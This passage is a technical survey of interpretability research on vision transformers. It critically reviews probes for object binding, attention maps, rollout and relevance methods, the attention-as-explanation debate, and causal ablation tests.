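| DINOv2-Small | 1.00 | 86.7% | 14.1 |
| Supervised ViT-L | 0.39 | 84.2% | 11.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 0.65 | 82.9% | 10.3 |
| MAE ViT-L | 0.13 | 76.3% | 3.7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the ability depends on the pretraining objective, because MAE has the same architecture as the other models but barely beats the baseline. Their appendix includes a stronger baseline, which applies a single threshold to the distance between two patch embeddings and is right 77.2% of the time. MAE does worse than this baseline, while DINOv2-Large beats it by 13 percentage points.

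The comparison between models probably favours DINOv2. It processes a whole photograph at once, whereas Li and colleagues had to cut the same photograph into smaller crops for models such as CLIP. Tokens in different crops can't exchange information. If the probe's pairs span several crops, as the identical baseline suggests, CLIP processes the two tokens in some pairs as if they came from separate images.

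To test whether the model's own attention makes the same comparison, Li and colleagues replaced the learned W with the next layer's query and key matrices and trained only the constant b. The learned probe did better than this baseline. But the published formula puts a minus sign before the attention score, so a higher score makes "same" less likely. If the minus sign is more than a misprint, the baseline was bound to fail. The baseline also appears to pool all of a layer's heads, which could hide a few that track objects. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) found such heads by scoring each head separately.

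The paper's claim that IsSameObject "actively guides attention" rests on a correlation between the probe's scores at one layer and the attention weights at the next. The correlation was 0.16 and 0.20 in the two middle layers shown, so the scores account for 3 to 4% of the variation in attention. The distance between patches could produce a correlation this large if nearby patches attend to each other more and belong to the same object more often.

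### Identical cars and a small subspace

Li and colleagues made a harder test image containing two identical red cars, a red car of another brand and a red boat. In early layers the probe grouped patches that looked alike. In the middle layers it separated the individual cars, and in later layers it increasingly treated all the cars as one object. A linear probe for each patch's coordinates became markedly less accurate at layer 21 of 24. Li and colleagues suggest that the network uses position to distinguish identical objects and discards it once it is no longer useful. Position must be involved, because two patches with identical pixels and identical position embeddings would have identical tokens in every layer.

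They also ask how many dimensions the information occupies. They assume that each token is a sum of two parts,

$$h = f + b$$

where f describes features such as texture and shape, and b determines which other tokens belong to the same object. With four identical cars, aligned to the patch grid in the same way, f should be nearly the same for corresponding patches. Subtracting a patch of car A from the matching patch of car B, C or D should therefore leave only a difference in b. The differences formed three separate clusters, one for each car, along the three directions in which they varied most. Li and colleagues conclude that IsSameObject lies in a low-dimensional subspace.

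However, the three cars also differ from car A by three fixed shifts across the image, so a ViT whose tokens encoded only position could produce three clusters too. Any three average differences also fit into three dimensions. Li and colleagues count positional differences as part of b, so the experiment shows that location distinguishes the cars, but not that the model has a separate code for object membership.

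### Removing IsSameObject from the activations

The ablation used layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, where decoding worked best. Li and colleagues took b to be the token multiplied by the probe's matrix W, and shuffled b among the patches of each image. They then trained new linear classifiers to segment the image from the model's last layer. Semantic segmentation labels every patch with a class, and instance segmentation also separates objects of the same class. Both are scored by dividing the overlap between predicted and true regions by their union. The last column gives the DINO loss, which measures how badly the model does on its pretraining task.

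| Share of components shuffled | Semantic segmentation | Instance segmentation | DINO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.14% | 35.14% | 0.6182 |
| 50% | 41.03% | 31.39% | 0.6591 |
| 100% | 39.20% | 28.19% | 0.6749 |

In a second version, they replaced each patch's component with the average over its object, using the objects' true outlines. Instance segmentation rose from 35.14% to 37.02%. Semantic segmentation rose to 44.91% when they moved the component halfway to that average and fell to 43.59% when they replaced it completely.

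The rise in DINO loss is the most useful result, because it concerns the model's own output. It shows that later layers depend on something in the shuffled component. But this component may also contain class and position, and the experiment has no control that shuffles an equally large, unrelated part of each token. The segmentation scores are weaker evidence that the model uses binding information, since they come from newly trained classifiers and partly measure what a probe can decode. The second version gives the classifier the true object boundaries, which should help it separate objects. Li and colleagues list the lack of a causal link between binding and downstream performance among their limitations, although they make a stronger claim in the abstract.

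### A signal that weakens with distance

Two patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can do well on random pairs by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, tested how much the IsSameObject score depends on distance. He trained quadratic probes on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, then measured the average predicted probability for same-object pairs at each distance d. The results fit

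$$P(\text{same} \mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda} + c$$

where λ sets how quickly the probability falls and c is a floor that it approaches at long distances. In DINOv3, at an early layer, the probability was 0.74 for patches less than three apart. For the largest objects it had dropped to 0.50 at distances of 22 to 32 patches. The curves for objects of different sizes nearly coincided, at least up to about 15 patches. On a second set of photographs, COCO, the probability fell from 0.69 to 0.44, with λ ≈ 5.5 patches and c ≈ 0.43. CLIP showed a similar decline. MAE had almost no signal that could decline.

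Singal found the decline with three kinds of probe and concludes that it is a property of the representation, not the decoder. (His "linear probe" acts on the products of matching entries, so it is the diagonal quadratic probe.) But all three were trained on pairs in which distance helps predict the answer. A probe that could read only distance would learn that distant patches seldom belong to the same object, so its output would decline similarly. The floor of 0.43 is also hard to interpret. With equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, a probe with no information would output 0.5, so the floor does not by itself show that the model links distant patches.

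Singal's stronger evidence is that, at each model's best layer, the probe was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes. The gap hardly changed when he compared only pairs at similar distances, or only objects of similar size. A simple threshold on the similarity of the two tokens produced a gap of only 5 to 6 points. The probe's difficulty with same-class pairs agrees with how Li and colleagues' probe merged the red cars in late layers. Singal takes the floor to be the part of the signal that tracks class, because the two tend to rise and fall together across layers. He measured only four layers per model, though, and calls that pattern illustrative.

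### Matching distance and direction

In Singal's data, patches of partly hidden objects bound no better than patches of fully visible ones when he compared objects of similar size. The partly hidden objects tended to be larger, and without this control their patches seemed to bind 8 to 10 points better.

*Objects as Addresses* applies this kind of control to distance. Each positive pair consists of two patches of one object, and each negative pair of two patches from different objects of the same category in the same image. For every offset, such as three patches across and one down, the test includes equally many positive and negative pairs. Then

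$$P(\text{same} \mid \text{offset}) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

for every offset in the test, so no rule based on distance or direction can beat chance. Matching distance alone would leave a shortcut. People in photographs are mostly upright, for instance, so two patches five rows apart are more likely to lie on one person than two patches five columns apart.

The metric is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive pair scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 as chance. On COCO pairs of the same category, proximity alone reached 0.79 before matching and fell to chance afterwards. On matched pairs, the plain similarity of two tokens in the residual stream reached only 0.55 to 0.63 across eight ViTs. MAE scored 0.62 on the main test set and DINOv2 scored 0.56, the reverse of their order in Li and colleagues' table.

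These figures can't replace the 90.2%, because similarity is a cruder measure than a trained probe. Neither *Objects as Addresses* nor Singal ran the direct test, which would be to train the quadratic probe on matched pairs. That test would also need to control for object size, because two patches of one object can be ten patches apart only if the object is large, while patches of different objects can be that far apart even if both objects are small.

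Appearance is another shortcut, which Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) removed in *I Walk the Line* by using images of two identical blobs. They trained Li and colleagues' quadratic probe to decide whether two patches came from the same blob, then tested it on images in which they had randomly rotated the patches or shuffled them within each blob. Both changes break up the outline but leave each blob's patches in the same area. The probe was usually more accurate on intact blobs, so continuous outlines contribute to the signal. But its accuracy was far above the 50.1% baseline even on scrambled blobs, where proximity could still help. Disabling attention heads that respond to continuous contours often lowered accuracy more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones.

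### Which features belong together

A model may need to represent both which patches and which features belong to each object. An image of a red circle and a blue square contains the same four features as an image of a blue circle and a red square. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the information that distinguishes such images and measures it in bits. The paper criticizes IsSameObject, which three of the six researchers had also worked on, for assuming that each patch corresponds to a single, well-isolated object.

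Let F list which features are present anywhere in an image, O which objects are present, and Z the model's representation. An object here is a combination of features, such as "red circle". Binding information is the amount by which Z reduces uncertainty about O:

$$I(O;Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z)$$

H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects before one sees Z, and H(O | Z) is what remains afterwards. Some of this reduction comes merely from knowing the features. If nothing in the image is red, there can't be a red circle. Since O determines F, one can subtract that part:

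$$I(O;Z \mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z)$$

Huang and colleagues estimate these quantities by training probes to predict O and F from Z. A probe's average error in bits (its cross-entropy) is never lower than the true remaining uncertainty, so the first estimate can't be too high, apart from sampling error. The second could be too high or too low because it is the difference between two estimates.

Each test image contained 18 objects drawn from 64 combinations of 8 colours and 8 shapes, and the uncertainty about them was 39.9 bits. From the CLS token of DINOv2-Large, a linear probe recovered 14.3% of the binding information, a quadratic probe 44.9% and a four-layer network 48.5%. After the researchers subtracted what the features alone explain, the linear probe's share fell to 0.8%, but the quadratic probe's fell only to 37.9%. A more constrained quadratic probe, which multiplies one reading of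 colour by one reading of shape, lost only 2.4 bits. This suggests that much of the binding information in the CLS token takes the form of such a product.

In this experiment the quadratic probe cannot have created the binding by itself. If the CLS token contained only a list of features, two images with the same features in different combinations would produce the same vector, and no probe could tell them apart.

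The full set of patch tokens gave a much higher figure, 92.2%, with a probe that learns which patches to attend to and applies a quadratic readout to their weighted average. When the image contained the object, the probe's attention almost always peaked on one of the object's patches. The probe can succeed as long as each patch token keeps the colour and shape of its own object, so the two features are linked mostly by being stored at the same location. Still, the result shows that this information survives to DINOv2's last layer, where a model that receives all the patch tokens could use it. Huang and colleagues caution that their probes may also find information that the model's own readout cannot access.

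## What attention maps show about attended and ignored regions

Researchers use a probe to test what a token's vector contains, and an attention map to see which other tokens that token drew information from. They can draw the map without training anything because the model computes the attention weights itself. Each map covers only one token in one head of one layer, so it doesn't show everything the model took in.

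### From a row of weights to a picture

To make an attention map, a researcher chooses a layer, a head and a reading token, and takes that token's row of the attention matrix A. In ViT-B/16, the row has 197 weights. The CLS token has no position in the image, so the researcher leaves out its weight, arranges the other 196 in the 14 × 14 grid of patches, and enlarges the grid into a heat map that covers the image.

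An attention map shows different things depending on which token's row is plotted. For the two red circles, the CLS token's row in the last layer shows which tokens it attends to just before the model produces its answer from the CLS vector. The row of a patch in the left circle shows whether that patch attends to the right circle. One image gives 28,368 rows (12 layers × 12 heads × 197 tokens), so a few striking maps are weak evidence about the model unless the researcher fixed the selection rule in advance.

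Colours can also mislead, because software usually gives the brightest colour to the highest weight in each map. A head whose highest weight is 0.6 can therefore look as vivid as one whose highest weight is 0.006, which is barely above the 1/197 ≈ 0.005 each token would get if attention were spread evenly.

### What an average hides

Many published attention maps average the heads of a layer. If one head puts 60% of its attention on the right circle and the other eleven put 5% each on it, the average is 9.6%. The circle covers about 8% of the image, so the averaged map shows it getting only slightly more attention than it would if attention were spread evenly, and doesn't show that one head focuses on it.

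Heads in the same layer can attend to different regions. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) compared ViTs trained in six ways. They centred each patch's attention map on that patch, then averaged each head's maps over 5,000 photographs. Some heads attended almost only to the patch's own position, some to the neighbourhood around it and some to its row or column. All six models also had heads that attended to a spot at a fixed offset, such as just above the patch. Walmer and colleagues think ViTs need these offset heads to detect that two features are next to each other in a particular arrangement, which a CNN's filters do automatically. Averaging maps across heads can hide these differences, because a head that attends to the left neighbour and one that attends to the right have a symmetrical average, like the map of a head that cannot distinguish left from right.

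Averaging attention maps over images causes a different problem. In late layers of DINO, the averaged CLS maps are blobs in the middle of the picture, because these heads attend to the main object and photographers tend to center it.

From the middle layers on, the CLS maps of the supervised and CLIP models show sparse patterns that repeat across heads and layers and have no visible connection to the scene. Walmer and colleagues found that the models' features keep improving in those layers, so an uninterpretable map doesn't mean that a layer does nothing useful.

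### Measuring attention on a region

To compare the attention on two objects, researchers need numbers. The attention share of a region R, for reading token i, is

$$s_R = \frac{\sum_{j \in R} A_{ij}}{\sum_{j \in P} A_{ij}}$$

where P is the set of all image patches. A large region collects a large share even if every patch has the same weight. Attention density corrects for this by dividing the share of attention by the share of the image:

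$$D_R = \frac{s_R}{|R| / |P|}$$

A density of 1 is what perfectly even attention would give. Here is an invented example with two objects:

| Region | Share of image | Share of attention | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object A | 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| Object B | 10% | 10% | 1.0 |
| Background | 85% | 70% | 0.8 |

Object A gets twice as much attention as object B in total and four times as much per patch. The total ratio compares how much weight each object has in the average that the token receives. The per-patch ratio shows whether the head attends more to one object than its size explains.

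Published measures often don't correct for an object's area. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi, 2026) defines "Attention-on-Objects" as the attention on the object divided by all the attention on the image. An object that fills 60% of a photograph would score 0.6 if attention were spread evenly over the image. This isn't a problem when comparing two models on the same photographs, as the paper does, but it would distort a comparison between a large object and a small one.

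Density is also biased, because it can reach higher values for smaller objects. A region's share cannot exceed 100%, so the highest possible density is 20 for object A and 10 for object B. When a head concentrates strongly on whichever object it reads from, the smaller one will tend to have the higher density. A test of size comparison should therefore report both shares and densities.

Averaging density ratios over images can also mislead. If A's density is four times B's in one image and a quarter of B's in another, the ratios average about 2.1, although neither object has an overall advantage. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios gives the correct result, zero. Swapping the objects' positions is another control, because a head that always attends more to the left half of the image will seem to favour whichever object is there.

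### When a region counts as ignored

In the invented example, the background has a low density but still receives 70% of the attention, so calling it ignored would be odd. A region is unattended by a head, for a given reading token, if its density is far below 1. The model ignores a region if changing the region's contents does not change the output. An attention map can show that a region is unattended, but not that the model ignores it.

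A region that gets little weight in one attention map can still affect the answer, because another head or layer may attend to it or its content may arrive through an intermediate token. Suppose the CLS token puts almost no weight on the right circle in any layer. A patch in the left circle may still attend to the right circle in layer 4, and the CLS token may attend to that patch in layer 9. The answer then depends on both circles, although every CLS map shows only the left one. This would be an ordinary way to make the comparison in a same-different task.

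A patch's token in a late layer has absorbed content from elsewhere in the image, so a high weight on that patch is not the same as a high weight on the pixels there. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) tested whether patch tokens in late layers match what their part of the image shows. It applied each model's output step, which is normally applied to the CLS token, to every patch token, and checked whether the object's patches scored higher for the correct class than the background patches. The object's patches scored higher in 98.4% of images for a standard ViT-B/16 classifier, but in only 2.0% for CLIP's ViT-B/16. This does not prove that CLIP stores information about the object in the background patches, because CLIP never learned to apply its output step to patch tokens. But it is a reason not to read a late-layer attention map as a map of the image.

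A high attention weight also doesn't show what the head copied from a patch, because that depends on the patch's value vector. For example, a patch with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06. A patch with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2 looks dark on the map but contributes a vector of length 0.2, more than three times as long.

An attention map does not show why a weight is high. One head may attend to the circle on the right because it is red, and another because of its position. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates such cases by splitting each token into two parts. The positional part is the average of all tokens at that position over many images, minus the overall average, and the content part is the remainder. The attention score between two tokens is a product of a query and a key,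 so it splits into content–content, content–position and position–position terms. In both a supervised ViT and DINOv2, the content–content terms were the strongest, and different heads specialized in different combinations. This explains where the scores come from, but what the head copies also depends on the values.

### Register tokens

Some of the attention to background patches has little to do with what those patches show. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2024) describes how large ViTs use the tokens of a few uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. These tokens become unusually long vectors and lose much of the detail about their own part of the image. The paper's remedy was to add a few tokens that belong to no patch, called register tokens, which store this information instead. In models without these extra tokens, the background patches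 used for storage can also be called registers.

*Objects as Addresses* gives an example from SigLIP, a relative of CLIP that has neither a CLS token nor extra registers. In the head that the researchers examined, every patch sent about a third of its attention to the same patch. With 196 patches, that patch has a density of about 65. The researchers' method for predicting where a head reads failed on this head until they left out the two most-attended patches of each image.

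Such a patch matters for a comparison in two ways. If it lies on one of the two objects, that object's attention share will be far too high. If it has collected information about both objects, a CLS token that reads from it gets that information, but the map shows a bright spot on an empty wall. Most maps leave out the weights on CLS and register tokens, but this solves neither problem because the patch is part of the image grid.

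### Combining the layers: rollout and relevance

Since information can travel through intermediate tokens, researchers have tried to combine the maps of all layers into one. Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed attention rollout in 2020, for language models. It treats each layer as a mixing step. The method averages the weights over heads to get one matrix Ā for each layer, then adds the identity matrix I, which stands for what each token keeps of itself in the residual stream, and multiplies the layers together:

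$$\tilde{A}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{A}_\ell + I\right), \qquad M = \tilde{A}_{12}\,\tilde{A}_{11} \cdots \tilde{A}_{1}$$

The CLS token's row of M is the final map. Suppose the CLS token in a two-layer network never attends directly to the right circle. In layer 1, a background patch attends to the circle with a weight of 0.8, and in layer 2, the CLS token attends to that patch with a weight of 0.9. Rollout halves both weights and multiplies them, so this route adds 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18 to the circle's score, while the CLS token's own attention maps would show zero for the circle.

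In their review *In Transformer We Trust?*, Mondal and Jagtap (2026) report that rollout tracked the influence of words in language models better than raw attention did. On images, they say, it often produces noisy maps because it ignores skip connections (the additions to the residual stream) and nonlinear steps such as those in the MLP. Rollout does represent skip connections, using the identity matrix, but it assumes that each token keeps exactly half of itself in every layer, which no model guarantees. It also has the faults that come from averaging over heads, and it leaves out the values. Mondal and Jagtap add that its maps are the same for every class, which makes it a poor tool for a same-different task because it cannot separate the evidence for "same" from the evidence for "different".

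Hila Chefer and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with a method that starts from one chosen answer, such as "same", and works backwards. It gives that answer's output a relevance of 1 and passes the relevance down the network, with each unit dividing its amount among its inputs according to how much they contributed, so that the total stays constant. Every attention weight ends up with a relevance r. The method multiplies r by the gradient g, which is positive if a higher weight would have raised the score for "same". It then sets negative products to zero, averages over the H heads and adds the identity matrix:

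$$C_\ell = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \left( g_{\ell h} \odot r_{\ell h} \right)^{+}$$

Here ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, and ⁺ sets negative entries to zero. The last step multiplies the matrices of all layers together, as in rollout.

Researchers still use this method in 2026. Van der Wal and colleagues drew their maps with it and state in passing that it is more accurate than raw attention or rollout. Their "attention" on objects is therefore relevance, not attention weights. Schaffer and colleagues mention the computation it requires, since it needs a backward pass through the network.

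Mondal and Jagtap argue for their method on the grounds that its maps neatly pick out the object of the chosen class. But a neat outline doesn't prove that a map is accurate, because the model may be relying on the background. Van der Wal and colleagues show photographs that a ViT classified correctly and with high confidence while its map lay mostly outside the object.

The method has two further weaknesses when applied to comparisons. Removing negative products also removes regions that count against "same", which could include the feature that differs between the two objects. And a relevance map has only one number per patch, so it may mark both circles whether the model compared them or judged each separately.

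### The dispute over attention as explanation

All these methods assume that attention weights are related to the reasons for an answer. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that they often aren't. They tested networks that process text, mostly recurrent networks, a type older than the transformer. The weights often did not match other measures of which words mattered, such as gradients. Jain and Wallace also searched for alternative weights as different from the original ones as possible. In many cases they found weights that moved the attention to other words but left the prediction practically unchanged, which means that neither set of weights can be taken as the reason for the prediction.

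Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights for each text separately, without showing that any single trained network would produce all the altered weights. They also argued that an answer can have several valid explanations, so a second map does not refute the first.

In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) consider the dispute settled by a distinction they credit to Wiegreffe and Pinter. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people and faithful if it correctly describes what the model does. A map on which the CLS token attends to both cups before the model answers "same" is plausible, but it is faithful only if the answer depends on that attention.

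Supporters of Jain and Wallace can fairly reply that this concedes their main point, because readers usually take a published attention map as the reason for the model's answer, and the map alone does not show that it is. Supporters of Wiegreffe and Pinter can reply that Jain and Wallace did not show the attention weights to be irrelevant either. Whether the weights explain the answer may depend on the model and task.

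If an attention map is faithful, removing the regions it marks as important should change the output a lot, and removing those it marks as unimportant should change it little. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, though both maps may be faithful. They also report that in language models the heads with the highest average attention weights were not necessarily the most important for the task.

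### A head that reads from the right-hand object

One small model does pass such a test. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, trained image and text networks together, as in CLIP, on images that were each a row of ten pixels. An object is one pixel whose value, from 1 to 20, gives its identity, and a caption states, for example, that 17 is on the left of 19. In training, the model saw all 20 objects alone but only 15 of them in pairs, which left pairs of the other five for testing. It learned to match new pairs with the right caption if training included enough different objects. Adding more arrangements of the same objects made little difference.

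The experiment used an image network reduced to one attention layer with four heads and no MLP, so the CLS token's output came from a single attention step. One head gave most of its attention to the right-hand object, whichever object that was. The other three tended to attend more to the left-hand object, so averaging over all four heads would have obscured this difference.

Simple algebra shows why the network needs heads that give the two objects different weights. Suppose that the value of each object is the sum of an identity part (v₁₇ or v₁₉) and a position part (p_left or p_right). A head that weights both objects equally adds up (v₁₇ + p_left) + (v₁₉ + p_right). Swapping the objects gives the same sum, so the output can't be used to tell which is on the left. If the head instead gives weight a to the left object and a different weight b to the right, the identity parts add up to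 a·v₁₇ + b·v₁₉ in one arrangement and a·v₁₉ + b·v₁₇ in the other. These sums differ by (a − b)(v₁₇ − v₁₉), which is nonzero whenever the two identity parts differ.

The asymmetry came from the position embeddings. Yamamoto and colleagues split each attention score into four terms, according to whether the token embedding or the position embedding supplied the query and the key. The term that combines the CLS token's own embedding with the position of each pixel rose steadily from left to right. The identity term favoured object 19 over object 17, but the position term outweighed it, so the right-hand object got more attention in both arrangements.

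Removing the position term from the scores of all four heads reduced accuracy on new pairs to about 50%. The network could still tell which two objects were in the image but not which was on the left. Removing position from the values while leaving the scores unchanged also reduced accuracy to 50%. A researcher with only the attention maps would have found the selective head but missed the role of position in the values.

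The same pattern appeared in a version with 4 × 4 images, where the model matched 98% of new pairs correctly. Yamamoto and colleagues leave open whether large models trained on photographs work this way. Picking out the object on the right is also easier than comparing how two objects look, since a head can do it without matching any content across the image.

### Heads that follow a contour

Tartaglini and Lepori looked for heads that respond to a relation between neighbouring patches, namely whether an outline continues from one to the next. They found them in seven pretrained ViTs. For each head, they took an image of a single blob, chose a patch on its edge and slid the content of that patch out of line step by step. At each step they measured the highest weight with which the neighbouring edge patches read from it. They then repeated this with the chosen patch rotated by 90 or 270 degrees,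 which keeps its pixels but breaks the outline. The continuity score is

$$S(t) = \frac{\text{highest weight with the patch displaced by } t}{\text{highest weight with the patch also rotated}}$$

with values below 1 set to 1. For some heads S was well above 1 when the outline lined up and fell as the displacement grew. Most of them were in the first four layers.

The heads' scores correlated across blobs, open curves and photographed objects, with an average coefficient of 0.66, so the same heads tend to respond to all three. In untrained networks, every head outside the first layer scored 1. The score is a ratio, so it does not measure the amount of attention involved. A head that raises its weight from 0.001 to 0.008 gets the same score as one that raises it from 0.1 to 0.8.

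Tartaglini and Lepori disabled the five highest-scoring continuity heads before the probed layer by replacing their output with its average. This often hurt the IsSameObject probe more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. As a control, they disabled 20 random sets of heads, matching the number of continuity heads disabled in each layer. Disabling the continuity heads had a more selective effect than disabling the random sets in at least one layer of each model.

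This standard is lenient because there are about a dozen layers, and at least one would probably favour the chosen heads by luck. Tartaglini and Lepori call the results positive but "somewhat preliminary", partly because many models have more than five such heads and the random sets may have included some of them. The test also measures a probe's accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the model's own output depends on the heads.

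### Patches of one object read from the same place

*Objects as Addresses* tests whether attention distinguishes two objects of the same category, such as two zebras. It uses the matched pairs described earlier, in which category, distance and direction can't be used to tell the objects apart. The researchers chose the best layer and head for each model on 102 images, then tested them on other images. The table gives the AUC (0.5 is chance) for 1,414 COCO photographs. "Residual" and "value" measure how similar two patches' vectors are, and "attention" measures how much the two patches attend to each other.

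| Model | Residual | Value | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.586 | 0.588 | 0.608 |
| DINOv2 | 0.565 | 0.616 | 0.738 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 0.565 | 0.589 | 0.730 |
| DINOv3 | 0.602 | 0.606 | 0.765 |
| MAE | 0.610 | 0.659 | 0.765 |
| CLIP | 0.611 | 0.631 | 0.746 |
| SigLIP | 0.562 | 0.584 | 0.702 |
| Supervised | 0.594 | 0.592 | 0.625 |

Attention separates individuals best in all eight models, though only by a small margin in DINO and the supervised ViT. The residual stream must already contain the information that distinguishes them, because queries and keys are linear functions of it. A selected head separates individuals better than plain similarity over all 768 entries because it picks out the relevant entries.

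The heads did even better when the researchers compared where two patches read from instead of how much they read from each other. In DINOv2 the score rose from 0.738 to 0.818. To summarize where a patch reads, they took the average position of its attention, called its attention address:

$$\mu_i = \sum_{j \in P} \tilde{A}_{ij}\, p_j$$

where p_j is the row and column of patch j and Ã is the attention rescaled to add up to one over the image patches. Two different body parts of one person tend to share an address in DINOv2. On pairs such as a head and a torso, again matched for offset, the address told one person from two with an AUC of 0.935, compared with 0.651 for residual similarity. (An address is an average, so it need not be a place that the head reads from. A patch that divides its attention equally between two circles has its address in the empty space between them.)

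Heads that merely attend to nearby patches might also produce shared addresses, so the researchers built artificial maps that depended only on distance and had the same average attention distance as the real ones. On the matched pairs, these maps scored 0.518, compared with 0.870 for the real addresses. Maps taken from a different image scored 0.523.

The identical-copies test shows that appearance does not determine an object's address. The researchers pasted two pixel-identical copies of a zebra onto a natural background, using three zebras and three backgrounds. The copies had separate addresses in all nine combinations. When the researchers moved one copy, its address in DINOv2 moved by 4.7 patches on average, while the other copy's address moved by 1.0. But a head that reads from nearby patches would also pass this test, so the evidence that addresses follow objects and not just places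 comes mainly from the matched pairs.

### Redirecting the head

The researchers then tried to change where one DINOv2 head reads. They averaged its keys at each position over many images and found that a quadratic function of row and column described 91% of the variation between positions. Through this pattern, a query gives each place with row r and column c the score

$$F(r, c) = \alpha r + \beta c + \gamma r^2 + \delta c^2 + \varepsilon r c$$

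The five coefficients come from the query, and *Objects as Addresses* calls them the query's spatial request. The linear terms alone can only favour one side of the image, as in the toy model of Yamamoto and colleagues. Adding the squared terms lets the score peak somewhere in between, such as at the position of one of two zebras.

In 215 photographs with several people, the query of a patch on person A was changed just enough to give it the request of a patch on person B. The attention on B minus the attention on A was −0.50 before the edit and +0.22 afterwards. Random changes of the same size that did not alter the request had almost no effect (−0.49). In six of the other seven models, the same kind of edit reversed which person the selected head attended to more.

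Editing a head's query is expected to change where the head reads, since the query determines the attention weights. The control also shows that five directions out of 64 largely determine which person the head reads from. However, the edit was large, at 60% of the query's length on average, and it also changed how the query interacts with parts of the keys that the quadratic pattern leaves out. *Objects as Addresses* acknowledges that the experiment therefore doesn't show that the spatial score is the only cause.

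The effect also faded quickly. In the next two layers, the heads that best separate individuals shifted slightly towards B but still attended more to A, with differences of −0.25 and −0.24. The researchers measured only attention, not the model's output, so the experiment doesn't show whether redirecting this head would change any answer that depends on telling the two people apart.

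## Testing whether the model uses what a probe can read

Suppose a linear probe can read the number of objects in an image from a ViT's CLS token halfway through the network. It is tempting to conclude that the model uses this information when it answers the question "how many?". The argument would go like this:

1. A probe predicts a property from the vectors at some layer, on new images and better than suitable controls.
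2. So the vectors at that layer contain information about the property.
3. So later layers read this information.
4. So the model's answer depends on it.

If the controls are good, a high probe score shows that a vector contains the information. Later layers may still not read it, since they may pick out different parts of the vector than the probe does. Even if a later layer does read it, the answer may not depend on it, because another layer can cancel the effect or the same information can arrive by a second route.

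### Decoding and causing

Brain researchers face the same problem when they predict a person's response from recorded brain activity. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, analysed it with causal graphs, in which an arrow from X to R means that setting X to a different value from outside would change the probabilities of R. Their first counterexample has this core:

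$$X_1 \leftarrow H \rightarrow R$$

When a hidden cause H affects both a recorded signal X₁ and a response R, X₁ can predict R even if changing X₁ would not change R. In a ViT that counts objects, H could be the patch tokens in a middle layer, X₁ a patch token after the last layer, and R the answer. That last-layer token may contain the count, but it can't affect the answer if the classifier takes only the CLS token as input.

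A cause can also add nothing to decoding:

$$X_2 \rightarrow X_1 \rightarrow R$$

Here X₂ affects R only through X₁, so anyone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about R from X₂. A decoder that receives both can give X₂ a weight of zero, although the response depends on it. In the same way, a probe that takes in all layers of a ViT at once could ignore an early layer that the answer depends on. (A probe on X₂ alone would still succeed.)

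Weichwald and colleagues do allow a signal to be ruled out as a cause of the response if the two are statistically independent. This rule assumes faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where the arrows in the causal graph make them so. Relational comparisons can violate this assumption, so a feature can affect the answer without being correlated with it. In a balanced set of red and blue pairs, for example, the colour of the left object is statistically independent of whether the objects match, because red and blue objects have a matching partner equally often. Yet recolouring the left object always changes the correct answer.

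### Removing or adding a direction

Researchers can change any activation in a network and rerun the remaining layers, which they cannot do with a brain recording. The model causally uses a property if changing only its representation of that property changes its output in the predicted way.

The simplest change is to remove a direction. If w is a probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, the new token is

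$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

For example, if h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), then h · w = 2 and h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of h′ and w is zero, as it is for every token treated this way. But zero may be an unusual value for this component. Adding m·w to h′, where m is the component's average over the data set, gives every token a typical value instead.

A higher probe error after the removal is not evidence that the model uses the removed information, and the same is true of Sanghavi's depth-direction ablation. Testing for use requires measuring the effect on the model's own output and comparing it with the effect of other changes to the activations, since almost any sufficiently large change will damage the output somehow.

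Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a good example of such controls in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, although they study language models rather than ViTs. They removed the direction that separates a model's average text vector from its average image vector while the model solved problems in plain text. Removing it at one layer of Chameleon-7B lowered accuracy on a navigation task by 27.6 percentage points but raised it by 5.6 points on a logic task, so the damage was not general. No random direction had as large an effect. But a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions usually holds very little of a vector, so removing it changes the vector less. The researchers therefore also removed directions that held as much of the vectors' squared length as the text–image direction. In this comparison, removing the text–image direction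 lowered accuracy by 15.2 points more on the spatial task than on the logic task, while the average difference for the matched directions was −1.9 points. The IsSameObject ablation had no control of this kind.

Researchers can also add a direction:

$$h' = h + \beta w$$

If w represents "same", adding it with a positive β should make that answer more likely, and a negative β should make it less likely. This is more specific than predicting only that the intervention will harm performance. Adding a direction for an unrelated property with the same strength should not change the answer. β should also stay within the range over which the component normally varies.

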